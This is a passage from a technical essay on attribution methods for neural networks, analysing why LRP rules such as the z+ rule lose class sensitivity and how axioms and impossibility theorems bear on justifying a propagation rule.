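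Gu and colleagues ruled out neglected higher-order Taylor terms as the cause and blamed the ReLU masks and max-pooling layers. These determine which neurons can receive any relevance, and they are the same for every class.

The masks and pooling layers can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient passes through them too. In Khakzar and colleagues' comparison, the gradient's maps for two classes had a similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.99 for the z⁺-rule. The masks may explain the similarity of the gradient's maps, but the rest of the z⁺-rule's similarity must come from the way it divides relevance, which is the cause identified in the matrix argument.

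### Why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT do not converge

The cone argument fails for LRP-0 because its matrices contain negative entries, so a neuron's heatmap is no longer an average of the heatmaps below it. Suppose the two-neuron layers have rows $(1.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,1.5)$ instead. The columns still add up to 1, but every layer doubles the difference between the classes. After five layers, the heatmap is $(16.5,-15.5)$ for class 1 and $(-15.5,16.5)$ for class 2. These heatmaps depend strongly on the class, but their scores are large and nearly cancel.

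Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, as the αβ-rule with $\alpha=2$ shows. A rough calculation suggests why, using wide layers in which each neuron receives 55 contributions of 1 and 45 of −1, arranged at random. The table gives the factor by which one layer typically multiplies the length of the difference between two relevance vectors with the same total.

| Rule | Factor per layer |
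|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | 0.09 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 0.23 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | 0.29 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.47 |
| αβ-rule, α = 5 | 0.89 |
| LRP-0 | 0.99 |

In a wide layer, the positive and negative shares of the difference mostly average out, and only large shares can make up for this. LRP-0 produces large shares because it divides by the neuron's small total of 10. The αβ-rule limits the size of the shares, which makes its maps less noisy but also removes their information about the class. Real weights are not random, so the numbers are only a guide, but they match the order in which the αβ-rules and LRP-0 converged in the experiments. They also suggest that the γ-rule slows the loss of class information but does not stop it.

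The 2017 version of DeepLIFT, which also avoids convergence, mixes positive and negative relevance at every weighted sum. To test whether this mixing prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive weights carried only positive relevance and negative weights only negative relevance. The altered method converged about as fast as the z⁺-rule. This is the most direct evidence for their account, because they changed one component and the method converged as they had predicted.

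*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that DeepLIFT, and all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified, respond when a model's weights are randomized. *When Explanations Lie* reports that PatternAttribution, which estimates each neuron's signal from data, also converges, but more slowly. The evidence for this is empirical, because the theorem does not cover PatternAttribution's matrices.

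### What composites repair

Many users of LRP apply a composite of rules instead of the z⁺-rule throughout, typically LRP-0 in the dense layers near the output and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below. Sixt and colleagues tested composites with $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change the maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. This is because the relevance vectors, as tracked by the convergence measure, stayed distinct through the dense layers but began to align as soon as the αβ-rule was applied.

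The resulting map is approximately

$$R\approx\sum_p\lambda_p\,c_p,$$

where $p$ runs over the positions in the last convolutional layer. Each $c_p$ is a fixed pattern of pixels around that position, and the number $\lambda_p$ depends on the class. In a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the composite can therefore highlight the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat". But if someone asks why the network answered "spaniel" and not "poodle", the composite can only change the brightness of the same patterns of edges on the dog. It can't show that one class depends on the ears and another on the texture of the fur if both lie within the same pattern.

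When a composite does work, it can locate objects well. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested attributions on grids of several images, where the relevance should fall on the image of the class being explained. An LRP configuration that propagates only positive contributions outperformed all the other methods, and increasing γ from 0 towards this limit generally helped too. A grid test scores whether relevance falls in the right cell, so it measures the $\lambda_p$ but captures little of the detail inside a cell.

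The composite was less effective on ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that it did not prevent global convergence. This network has only one dense layer, and the averaging layer below it passes the same gradient vector to every position. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix information from the whole image.

### Why contrastive variants leave the cause in place

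Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the class of interest:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}}=\max\big(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}}\big).$$

One way to compute $R_{\text{dual}}$ is to divide the same output score equally among all the other classes and propagate it down with the same rules. Another is to start from the original class but reverse the signs of its weights in the last layer. Subtracting $R_{\text{dual}}$ from the original map removes what the two maps have in common. In the paper's tests, the contrastive maps did better than ordinary LRP in a pointing game and in a test that removed the highlighted features.

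In the two-neuron example, subtracting the class 2 map from the class 1 map after five layers leaves $(0.00032,-0.00032)$, and the contrastive map is $(0.00032,0)$. This map correctly identifies the input that favours class 1, but it retains only 0.03% of the original relevance, and normalising it for display hides how little is left. Its scores also no longer add up to the output. With more layers, rounding errors would eventually exceed the remaining difference.

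Sixt and colleagues found that the contrastive LRP map looks much like the tiny difference between their cat and spaniel maps. Subtraction makes this difference visible, but the matrices still converge. Subtraction can also remove too much. In an example from *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the right neuron, so the wrong input receives the credit.

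Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts at the last dense layer, before propagating the signal further. This introduces negative entries where they matter most and increases class sensitivity. Sixt and colleagues point out that the z⁺ matrices in the layers below are unchanged, so the maps would become insensitive again if the network had more dense layers.

### Guided backpropagation and the input image

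Guided backpropagation fails in a similar way, although the theorem does not cover it. Discarding negative signals makes its backward pass nonlinear, so the pass can't be written as a fixed product of matrices. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed the method separately in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* and concluded that it approximately reconstructs the input.

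They started with a network that has random weights, one convolutional layer with filters $w_i$, and a dense output layer with weights $V_i$ for the class. For an image patch $y$, guided backpropagation returns

$$\sum_{i:\;w_i\cdot y>0}\max(0,V_i)\,w_i.$$

The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, and on average these point in the direction of the patch. Since the factors $\max(0,V_i)$ are never negative, the filters add up to a vector proportional to $y$. The class affects the sum only through the $V_i$, whose average after rectification is the same for every class. With many filters, the map therefore approaches the image whatever the class. The gradient uses $V_i$ without rectification, so positive and negative terms cancel and leave noise.

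By one estimate, about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1 if each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. The filters must be small. In an experiment with random weights, a convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons produced noise. Deconvolution produced a recognisable image only with max pooling.

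Nie and colleagues have no theorem for trained weights, which are not random. In their explanation, the convolutional layers of the trained VGG-16 filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and all neurons in the first dense layer have nearly the same map of the remaining patches. Adding such maps with non-negative weights can only give the same map again, much as in the cone argument. Two experiments support this explanation. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two random classes differed far less under guided backpropagation than under the gradient. When a small adversarial change made the network misclassify a panda as a "busby", the gradient map changed considerably while the guided map stayed almost the same.

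### The dispute over randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps do not change however many layers are randomized. This was partly wrong. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical in the early layers, but in their own runs, randomizing the last layer still had no effect. The 2018 results for gradient×input depended on the measure of similarity. After several blocks of weights were randomized, a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of the scores by absolute value remained similar. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

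Several of LRP's developers replied to this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which begins with a conflict between two kinds of test. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image one by one with blurred copies, and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients (an average of gradients along a path). Guided backpropagation and LRP had done worse in the randomization test.

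Part of their explanation is that noise does well in the randomization test. SSIM contains a term that depends on the covariance of two maps, and maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would score almost perfectly. Balduzzi and colleagues had found that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the low similarity of gradient maps after randomization may partly reflect noise. The same objection applies to rank correlation and to the squared difference between normalised maps.

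Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should not change completely when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no network built on top of them can respond to it either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. When the stronger group contributes positively, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more.

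Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomized. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing one layer were still clearly correlated, because much of the signal went around that layer. An accurate heatmap should therefore stay nearly the same, and the LRP heatmap did.

These arguments are convincing reasons not to rank methods by this test, since a lower similarity can mean more noise. But they don't justify a method whose map does not change at all. Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the parameters should change the explanation, and say that the score "should only be used as a binary test" of whether it does.

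Their reply also doesn't explain why the z⁺-rule is insensitive to class. The random-class test leaves all the weights unchanged, so neither skip connections nor half-randomized networks can explain similar maps. Noise can't explain them either, because it makes maps less alike. The argument about the lake still applies to regions that the lower layers ignore, which should be irrelevant to every class, but it doesn't explain why the remaining regions should have the same relative scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes.

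The occlusion results are compatible with this failure. Each map in the test explains one class, usually for a photograph with a single main object, and a map of that object will do well even if it would not change for another class. Guided backpropagation did well even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues think the problem stayed hidden for years because the common datasets also consist mostly of single-object photographs. They add that the problem may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are predictive and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

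Later work has changed the randomization test but kept the class test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial images, measures how much more complex a map becomes when the model's weights are randomized. If the map was already noisy, its complexity increases little. The paper also uses SSIM to compare maps for different classes, but warns that similar maps don't always indicate a fault in the method, because a class shared by both explanations can dominate them.

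Convergence to rank one is probably not the only cause of class insensitivity. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *CASE* that many widely used attribution methods give nearly identical maps for competing labels, across several convolutional architectures and datasets. Even though a signed rule avoids the failure that the theorem describes, one still has to test whether its maps distinguish between classes.

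## What a justified rule would have to satisfy

A signed rule such as LRP-0 keeps information about the class through many layers, but this doesn't make its scores correct. Judging whether a score is correct requires defining what it should measure, which is difficult even for a single neuron.

### A neuron that subtracts noise

Take the neuron from the earlier sections, with inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, and no bias. Suppose that the first input measures a signal $s$ with noise $n$ added, and that the second input measures only the noise:

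$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

Suppose a neuron receives the inputs $x_1=s+n$ and $x_2=n$, where the signal $s$ and the noise $n$ are independent, and outputs $x_1-x_2=s$. With $s=1$ and $n=2$, LRP-0 gives the inputs scores of 3 and −2, although the second input carries no information about the signal. If the noise rises to 5, the scores become 6 and −5, while the output is still 1.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), by Kindermans and colleagues, uses a linear model like this one to criticise LRP, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. A method for deep networks should correctly explain a linear model, which is the simplest neural network, and the paper shows that these methods do not. It distinguishes the function, the signal and the attribution. The weights $(1,-1)$ describe the function, which filters out the noise. They do not show where the signal is, because a good filter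 also has to give weight to inputs that contain only noise.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal from data. For a linear neuron with output $y$, they compute a pattern

$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)},$$

which measures how much input $i$ typically changes when the output rises by one. The estimated signal in that input is $p_i\,y$, and the rest is noise. PatternNet passes the patterns backward in place of the weights, to show the signal itself. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by its pattern:

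$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=w_{ij}\,p_{ij}\,R_j.$$

The shares add up to $R_j$, because $\sum_i w_ip_i=\mathrm{Cov}(y,y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)=1$. In the example, the output varies with the first input and is independent of the second, so the pattern is $(1,0)$ and the scores are 1 and 0. For ReLU neurons, the method estimates a separate pattern from the inputs that activate the neuron.

PatternAttribution is also deep Taylor decomposition with the estimated noise as the root point. Here that point is $(2,2)$, the same as for the z⁺-rule. The z⁺-rule gives the same scores, but only because it never assigns relevance to negative contributions.

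The two methods give different scores on a data set where the first input is pure noise, $n$, and the second is the noise minus the signal, $n-s$. With $n=3$ and $s=1$, the inputs are again 3 and 2 and the output is again the signal, but now only the second input contains the signal. The pattern is $(0,-1)$, so PatternAttribution has a root point of $(3,3)$ and gives scores of 0 and 1. The z⁺-rule still gives 1 and 0.

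The network, the input and the activations are the same in both cases, but the signal is in opposite places. No rule that uses only weights and activations can find the signal in both, so a rule meant to find it needs information about the data.

PatternAttribution estimates a pattern for each neuron separately. A hidden neuron's pattern shows what varies with that neuron's output, which may have little to do with the class. The product of the method's propagation matrices also converges toward a rank-one matrix over many layers, as it does with the z⁺-rule.

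### Right about the function, wrong about the data

Statisticians call the second input in the first data set a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove noise from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A marker in the body reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes. The disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

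Wilming, Budding and colleagues propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This minimum condition refers to the data, so researchers can construct datasets in which they know which features meet it. They did this with synthetic images and linear classifiers, and tested LRP, DTD and many other methods. Most of the methods failed to distinguish the important pixels from the suppressors.

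Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the scores exactly for a problem with two features. Only the first feature carries the signal, and the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

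If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise is three times as strong in the first feature, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's, so keeping only the highest-scoring features would not remove the suppressor. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, including the pattern, all used the statistics of the training data.

Perturbation tests don't reveal the problem. In the example, setting the second input to zero changes the output from 1 to 3, which makes the prediction wrong, so a method that highlights this input scores well on such a test. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for pixel flipping, a common version of the test.

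Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that researchers usually design an algorithm first and then look for uses, so the algorithm ends up defining the problem it solves. They want researchers to start with what a user needs to know, turn this into a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, and check the method by proof and on data with known answers. They conclude that no single explanation can answer every user's question. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, while a developer may want to know which inputs the model can do without.

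A defender of LRP can reply that the model does use the second input. Its function is $x_1-x_2$, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output by 2, which is what a score of −2 describes. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish between features that influence a model and features related to the target in their 2021 paper. The LRP-0 score is therefore correct as a description of the function, and wrong only if someone reads it as a description of the data. A score of zero would mislead the developer deciding which inputs to delete.

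I see no error in this reply's account of the function, but it doesn't settle what "using" an input means. Editing $x_2$ alone changes the output, but a change in the noise itself changes both inputs and leaves the output the same. Haufe and colleagues discuss an equivalent example and conclude that it calls into question the notion of a model "using a feature".

The statistical condition has a weakness too, because it excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 if two coin flips differ and 0 if they agree. The two flips together determine the target, but neither alone is associated with it, so under this condition neither counts as important. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and leave interactions to future work. Newer methods, such as the one in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions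 in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), extend the pattern idea to non-linear models. According to Haufe and colleagues, these methods meet the condition under well-defined assumptions.

### Axioms for explaining a function

If the target is the function, one can list properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took this approach because no experiment they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the image. Their scores compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and completeness means that the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. The other axioms are:

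- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the function does not depend on receives a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sums of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the function, and the features have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they receive equal scores.
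- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores.

The gradient fails the first of these. The function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero even though the output differs from its value at $x=0$. The z⁺-rule fails the dummy axiom in the earlier example of a network with an irrelevant input.

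Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because, by the chain rule, the derivatives along all paths through the hidden neurons combine to give the derivative of the whole function, whatever those neurons are. LRP and DeepLIFT use finite differences instead, for which the chain rule fails in general. The paper's formula does not quite show this, because ratios of differences between single numbers cancel like ordinary fractions. The failure appears when a neuron has several inputs. Each partial derivative has a definite value at a point, but each input's contribution to a finite change in a ReLU's output can depend on the order in which the inputs change.

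The paper's counterexample consists of two networks:

$$f=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big),\qquad g=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big).$$

The two functions are equal because their inner parts differ only when $x_1<1$, where both outputs are zero. At $(3,1)$ the output is 1. The table gives the scores, with a reference of zero for DeepLIFT.

| Method | Scores in $f$ | Scores in $g$ | Sum |
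|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, first version | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |

The objection therefore applies to LRP-0 only if the denominator excludes the bias. With the bias included, LRP-0 equals gradient×input and does not depend on the implementation, but its scores no longer add up to the output.

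The z⁺-rule violates the axiom even without biases. Consider the function $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with inputs that are never negative. If a single neuron computes it, the z⁺-rule gives scores of 1 and 1. The same function can be built from two hidden neurons:

$$x_1+x_2=\max(0,2x_1+x_2)-\max(0,x_1).$$

The hidden activations are 3 and 1. The z⁺-rule passes both units of relevance to the first hidden neuron, which divides them between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, so the scores become 4/3 and 2/3. LRP-0 passes 3 to the first hidden neuron and −1 to the second, and the inputs again receive 1 and 1. The γ-rule with $\gamma=1$ gives intermediate scores of 1.2 and 0.8.

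This happens because the z⁺-rule ignores the subtraction. In the full calculation, $2x_1-x_1$ leaves $x_1$, but the rule counts only the $2x_1$. The rule violates symmetry here, since it gives different scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same value. It also violates linearity, which would require the scores to be $(1,1)$, the difference between the hidden neurons' separate scores of $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

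### Should the implementation matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by pointing out that a network often has more parameters than its function needs. Training may then reach any of several parameter settings for the same function, and the scores should not depend on which one. Engineers also rewrite trained networks without changing their function, for instance by folding normalization layers into adjacent layers.

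Someone could also exploit the dependence. If the hidden neurons compute $99x_1+x_2$ and $98x_1$, their difference is still $x_1+x_2$, but the z⁺-rule now gives scores of 1.98 and 0.02. A company could hide its model's use of the second input this way without changing the model's predictions.

The case against the implementation invariance axiom rests on the purpose of the explanation. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and a method that depends only on the function can't reveal the difference. Researchers who use attributions to find circuits or attention heads want to know how a particular network computes its function, so for them a score that changes with the implementation may be correct.

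This argument is convincing for hidden neurons' scores, but it doesn't justify the z⁺-rule's input scores. The second network subtracts $x_1$, and a faithful account of its internal computation would include that step, which the z⁺-rule leaves out. LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons scores of 3 and −1, which reflect how this network works, and still gives the inputs 1 and 1. In a ReLU network, a method can therefore describe the implementation at the hidden layers without letting it alter the input scores. Attention layers in transformers make this harder.

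### Uniqueness theorems

The best-known method with a uniqueness theorem is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $d$ features, the score is

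$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Only this formula satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every $v$. But the theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Absent features can be set to a baseline, averaged over values from the data, or estimated from the features that are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the last two choices agree only when the features are independent. For the neuron that subtracts noise, a baseline of zero gives the same 3 and −2 as LRP-0. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues found that a choice of $v$ based on explained variance can give a suppressor a score of exactly zero.

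Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

In their pair of equivalent networks, the output is zero along the first half of the line from the origin to $(3,1)$, and the gradient is $(1,-1)$ along the second half. Integrating the gradient along this line gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, which add up to the output at $(3,1)$.

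Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because neither input raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". Choosing between them requires a further principle for allocating effects that inputs produce only together.

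They argued for the uniqueness of integrated gradients in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) challenged the first step, and Lerma and Lucas had already found counterexamples to the second.

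The first step borrowed a theorem about cost sharing. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain that machine learning differs too much from cost sharing for the theorem to carry over directly. They add the axiom that no score may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They show that, with this axiom, the permitted methods for smooth functions are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never turn back. The Shapley value is one of these averages.

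The second step fails because symmetry applies only to features with equal values, so it does not restrict the path at $(1,3)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair this by also requiring that the scores stay the same when a feature's units change and the model is adjusted to match. Rescaling the second feature turns $(1,3)$ into $(1,1)$, where symmetry does require the straight line. They also prove uniqueness from several other sets of axioms. Even so, integrated gradients is not always defined for ReLU networks. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the whole line runs along the function's kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist.

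LRP-0 satisfies all these axioms in ReLU networks without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient×input in such networks, because the gradient is constant along the line from the origin to the input. LRP-0 equals gradient×input there too. Hesse and colleagues also removed the biases from standard networks and found that this had little effect on accuracy in two areas of application. But this equivalence supports only LRP-0, whose noisy maps the z⁺-rule and the γ-rule were meant to improve.

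For those rules, Sixt and Landgraf pointed out in 2022 that DTD has no set of axioms with a uniqueness result comparable to Shapley's. In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proved a different kind of uniqueness result. They showed that LRP-0, the αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule are each the only way of passing relevance backward that conserves it and exactly matches a chosen reference, which specifies what fraction of a neuron's relevance each input should receive. The reference consists of the positive contributions for the z⁺-rule and the signed contributions for LRP-0. It is not surprising that only one rule matches these fractions once they are fixed. The theorem gives the rules a common form, but choosing a rule now means choosing a reference, and that choice still needs a justification.

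### From scores to the model's behaviour

Gibaru and Nyiri also state that relevance describes how the output is shared among the inputs, not how the output would respond to a change. Even if a rule satisfies all the axioms, its scores may not predict that response. LRP-0 satisfies them all in the small network of the first section, yet setting an input with a score of +6 to zero raised the output.

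Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They consider a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. For each hypothesis, they measure the user's probability of being right in the worst case over all models that fit it. A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for falling models and $1-p$ for rising ones, a total of 1. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no way of using its scores guarantees a higher total.

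Two functions of a single input show why:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=4x-6\max\!\big(0,x-\tfrac12\big).$$

Two functions of a single feature can both be 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=1$, even though one is rising at $x=1$ and the other is falling. Every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases, because the score depends on the total change since the baseline. It does not describe the behaviour near the input, which is what a user may be asking about. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because such a function can be one term of a sum without affecting the other features' scores.

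The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about and a class of models that can bend in this way, as ordinary ReLU networks can but linear models cannot. It also does not apply to the gradient when the changes are very small, since the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. The practical consequences can be serious. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which does not follow in general. In experiments on eight standard datasets, they also found failures on average, not only in the worst case.

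The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not make a method's scores informative about the model's local behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients is both complete and linear.

The theorem does not formally cover the z⁺-rule, which violates linearity. But with a single input, conservation alone causes the problem. If the biases are left out of the denominators, the z⁺-rule gives the input a score of 1 in both networks. LRP-0 with the biases included correctly distinguishes the networks, giving 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, but −2 is not the output of $g$. In networks with biases, conserving the output can therefore conflict with describing how the model responds.

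*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because it shows only that a simple summary cannot capture a very complex model. This understates the result, since the function $g$ has a single bend. *Sum-of-Parts* itself proves that scores for individual features must fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

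Correlated features cause a further problem for anyone who reads scores as facts about the world. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so a faithful ranking has to change from model to model and cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. This result does not prevent a rule from correctly explaining one particular trained network.

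Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times on altered inputs to answer it. A guarantee for a propagation rule, where one is possible, must be equally specific about how the input changes. LRP-0 has such a guarantee in ReLU networks without biases. Reducing an input by a given fraction lowers the output by that fraction of the input's score, as long as no neuron switches on or off. In the small network at $(3,1)$, the first input has a score of 6, so reducing it by a third, from 3 to 2, lowers the output by 2, from 4 to 2. Any further reduction switches on the second hidden neuron, and the guarantee no longer applies.

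The z⁺-rule gives scores of 4 and 0 at the same point. A third of the first score is 1.33, which does not match the fall of 2. The second input's score of 0 suggests that the output does not depend on it, but raising that input from 1 to 1.5 lowers the output from 4 to 3.

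## Later mathematical accounts of the rules

Besides deriving the propagation rules through deep Taylor decomposition, researchers have rewritten them as altered gradients, as ways of sharing out the effects of inputs, and as strategies in a game, and have calculated how large the resulting scores can become. Most of these accounts describe the rules well, by deriving their formulas from another starting point, but few give grounds for choosing one rule over the alternatives or guarantee anything about the scores.

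### Modified gradients

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2018), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks*, observed that several methods differ from gradient×input only in how the backward pass treats the activation function. Write an input's score as its value times a coefficient, $R_i=x_ic_i$, and calculate the coefficients from the output down:

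$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j\,c_j.$$

The weights are the network's own. The methods differ in the factor $g_j$, which stands where the chain rule has the derivative of the activation function $\sigma$:

| Method | Factor $g_j$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | $\sigma'(z_j)$ |
| LRP-0 | $\sigma(z_j)/z_j$ |
| LRP-ε | $\sigma(z_j)/(z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j))$ |
| DeepLIFT, first version | $\Delta a_j/\Delta z_j$ |

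For DeepLIFT, the coefficient multiplies the input's difference from its reference value. Integrated gradients is also a coefficient times such a difference.

Gradient×input uses the slope of the activation function at the present input, while LRP-0 uses the slope of the straight line from zero to the present input. For the earlier tanh neuron with a total of 2, these slopes are 0.07 and 0.48. If two inputs contribute 1 each, each input's score under either method equals that method's slope, but removing one input lowers the output by 0.20, which matches neither score. The LRP-0 scores add up to the output because the line from zero gives the change in output when both contributions are removed together.

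*Playing the Network Backward* notes that the αβ-rule does not fit this form. In the worked example, the neuron has contributions 3 and −2 and an output of 1. With $\alpha=2$ its scores are 2 and −1, and no single factor $g$ can satisfy both $3g=2$ and $-2g=-1$. The rule uses two factors for each neuron, $\alpha a_j/z_j^+$ for positive weights and $\beta a_j/|z_j^-|$ for negative ones. The γ-rule does not fit either, because it boosts only the positive weights.

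If each neuron $j$ is allowed only a single factor $g_j$, conservation determines the rule. In a network without biases, neuron $j$ receives relevance $a_jc_j$ and passes down a total of $z_jg_jc_j$. These are equal only if $g_j=a_j/z_j$, which is LRP-0. The αβ-rule and the γ-rule can conserve relevance in other ways only because they treat positive and negative weights differently, which the modified-gradient form does not justify.

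### Taylor interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, cover many more rules, including the αβ-rule. They expand the output around a baseline $b$ into all its Taylor terms, not only the first-order ones, and group the terms by the inputs that appear in them:

$$f(x)=f(b)+\sum_i\psi_i+\sum_{|S|>1}J(S).$$

The independent effect $\psi_i$ collects the terms that contain only input $i$. The interaction effect $J(S)$ collects the terms that contain exactly the inputs in the group $S$. In their example, a network recognises a study room by computing

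$$3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}},$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2.

An attribution method then amounts to a way of sharing these effects out:

$$R_i=\sum_j\lambda_{i,j}\,\psi_j+\sum_{|S|>1}\lambda_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the objects involved, so the book scores $3+2/3$ and the desk and lamp score $2/3$ each. Removing one object at a time credits every object with the whole interaction, which gives scores of 5, 2 and 2. These add up to 9, although the output is only 5. Almost any set of scores can be written in this form if the weights λ are free, so the substance of the result is in the formulas that Deng and colleagues derive for the weights.

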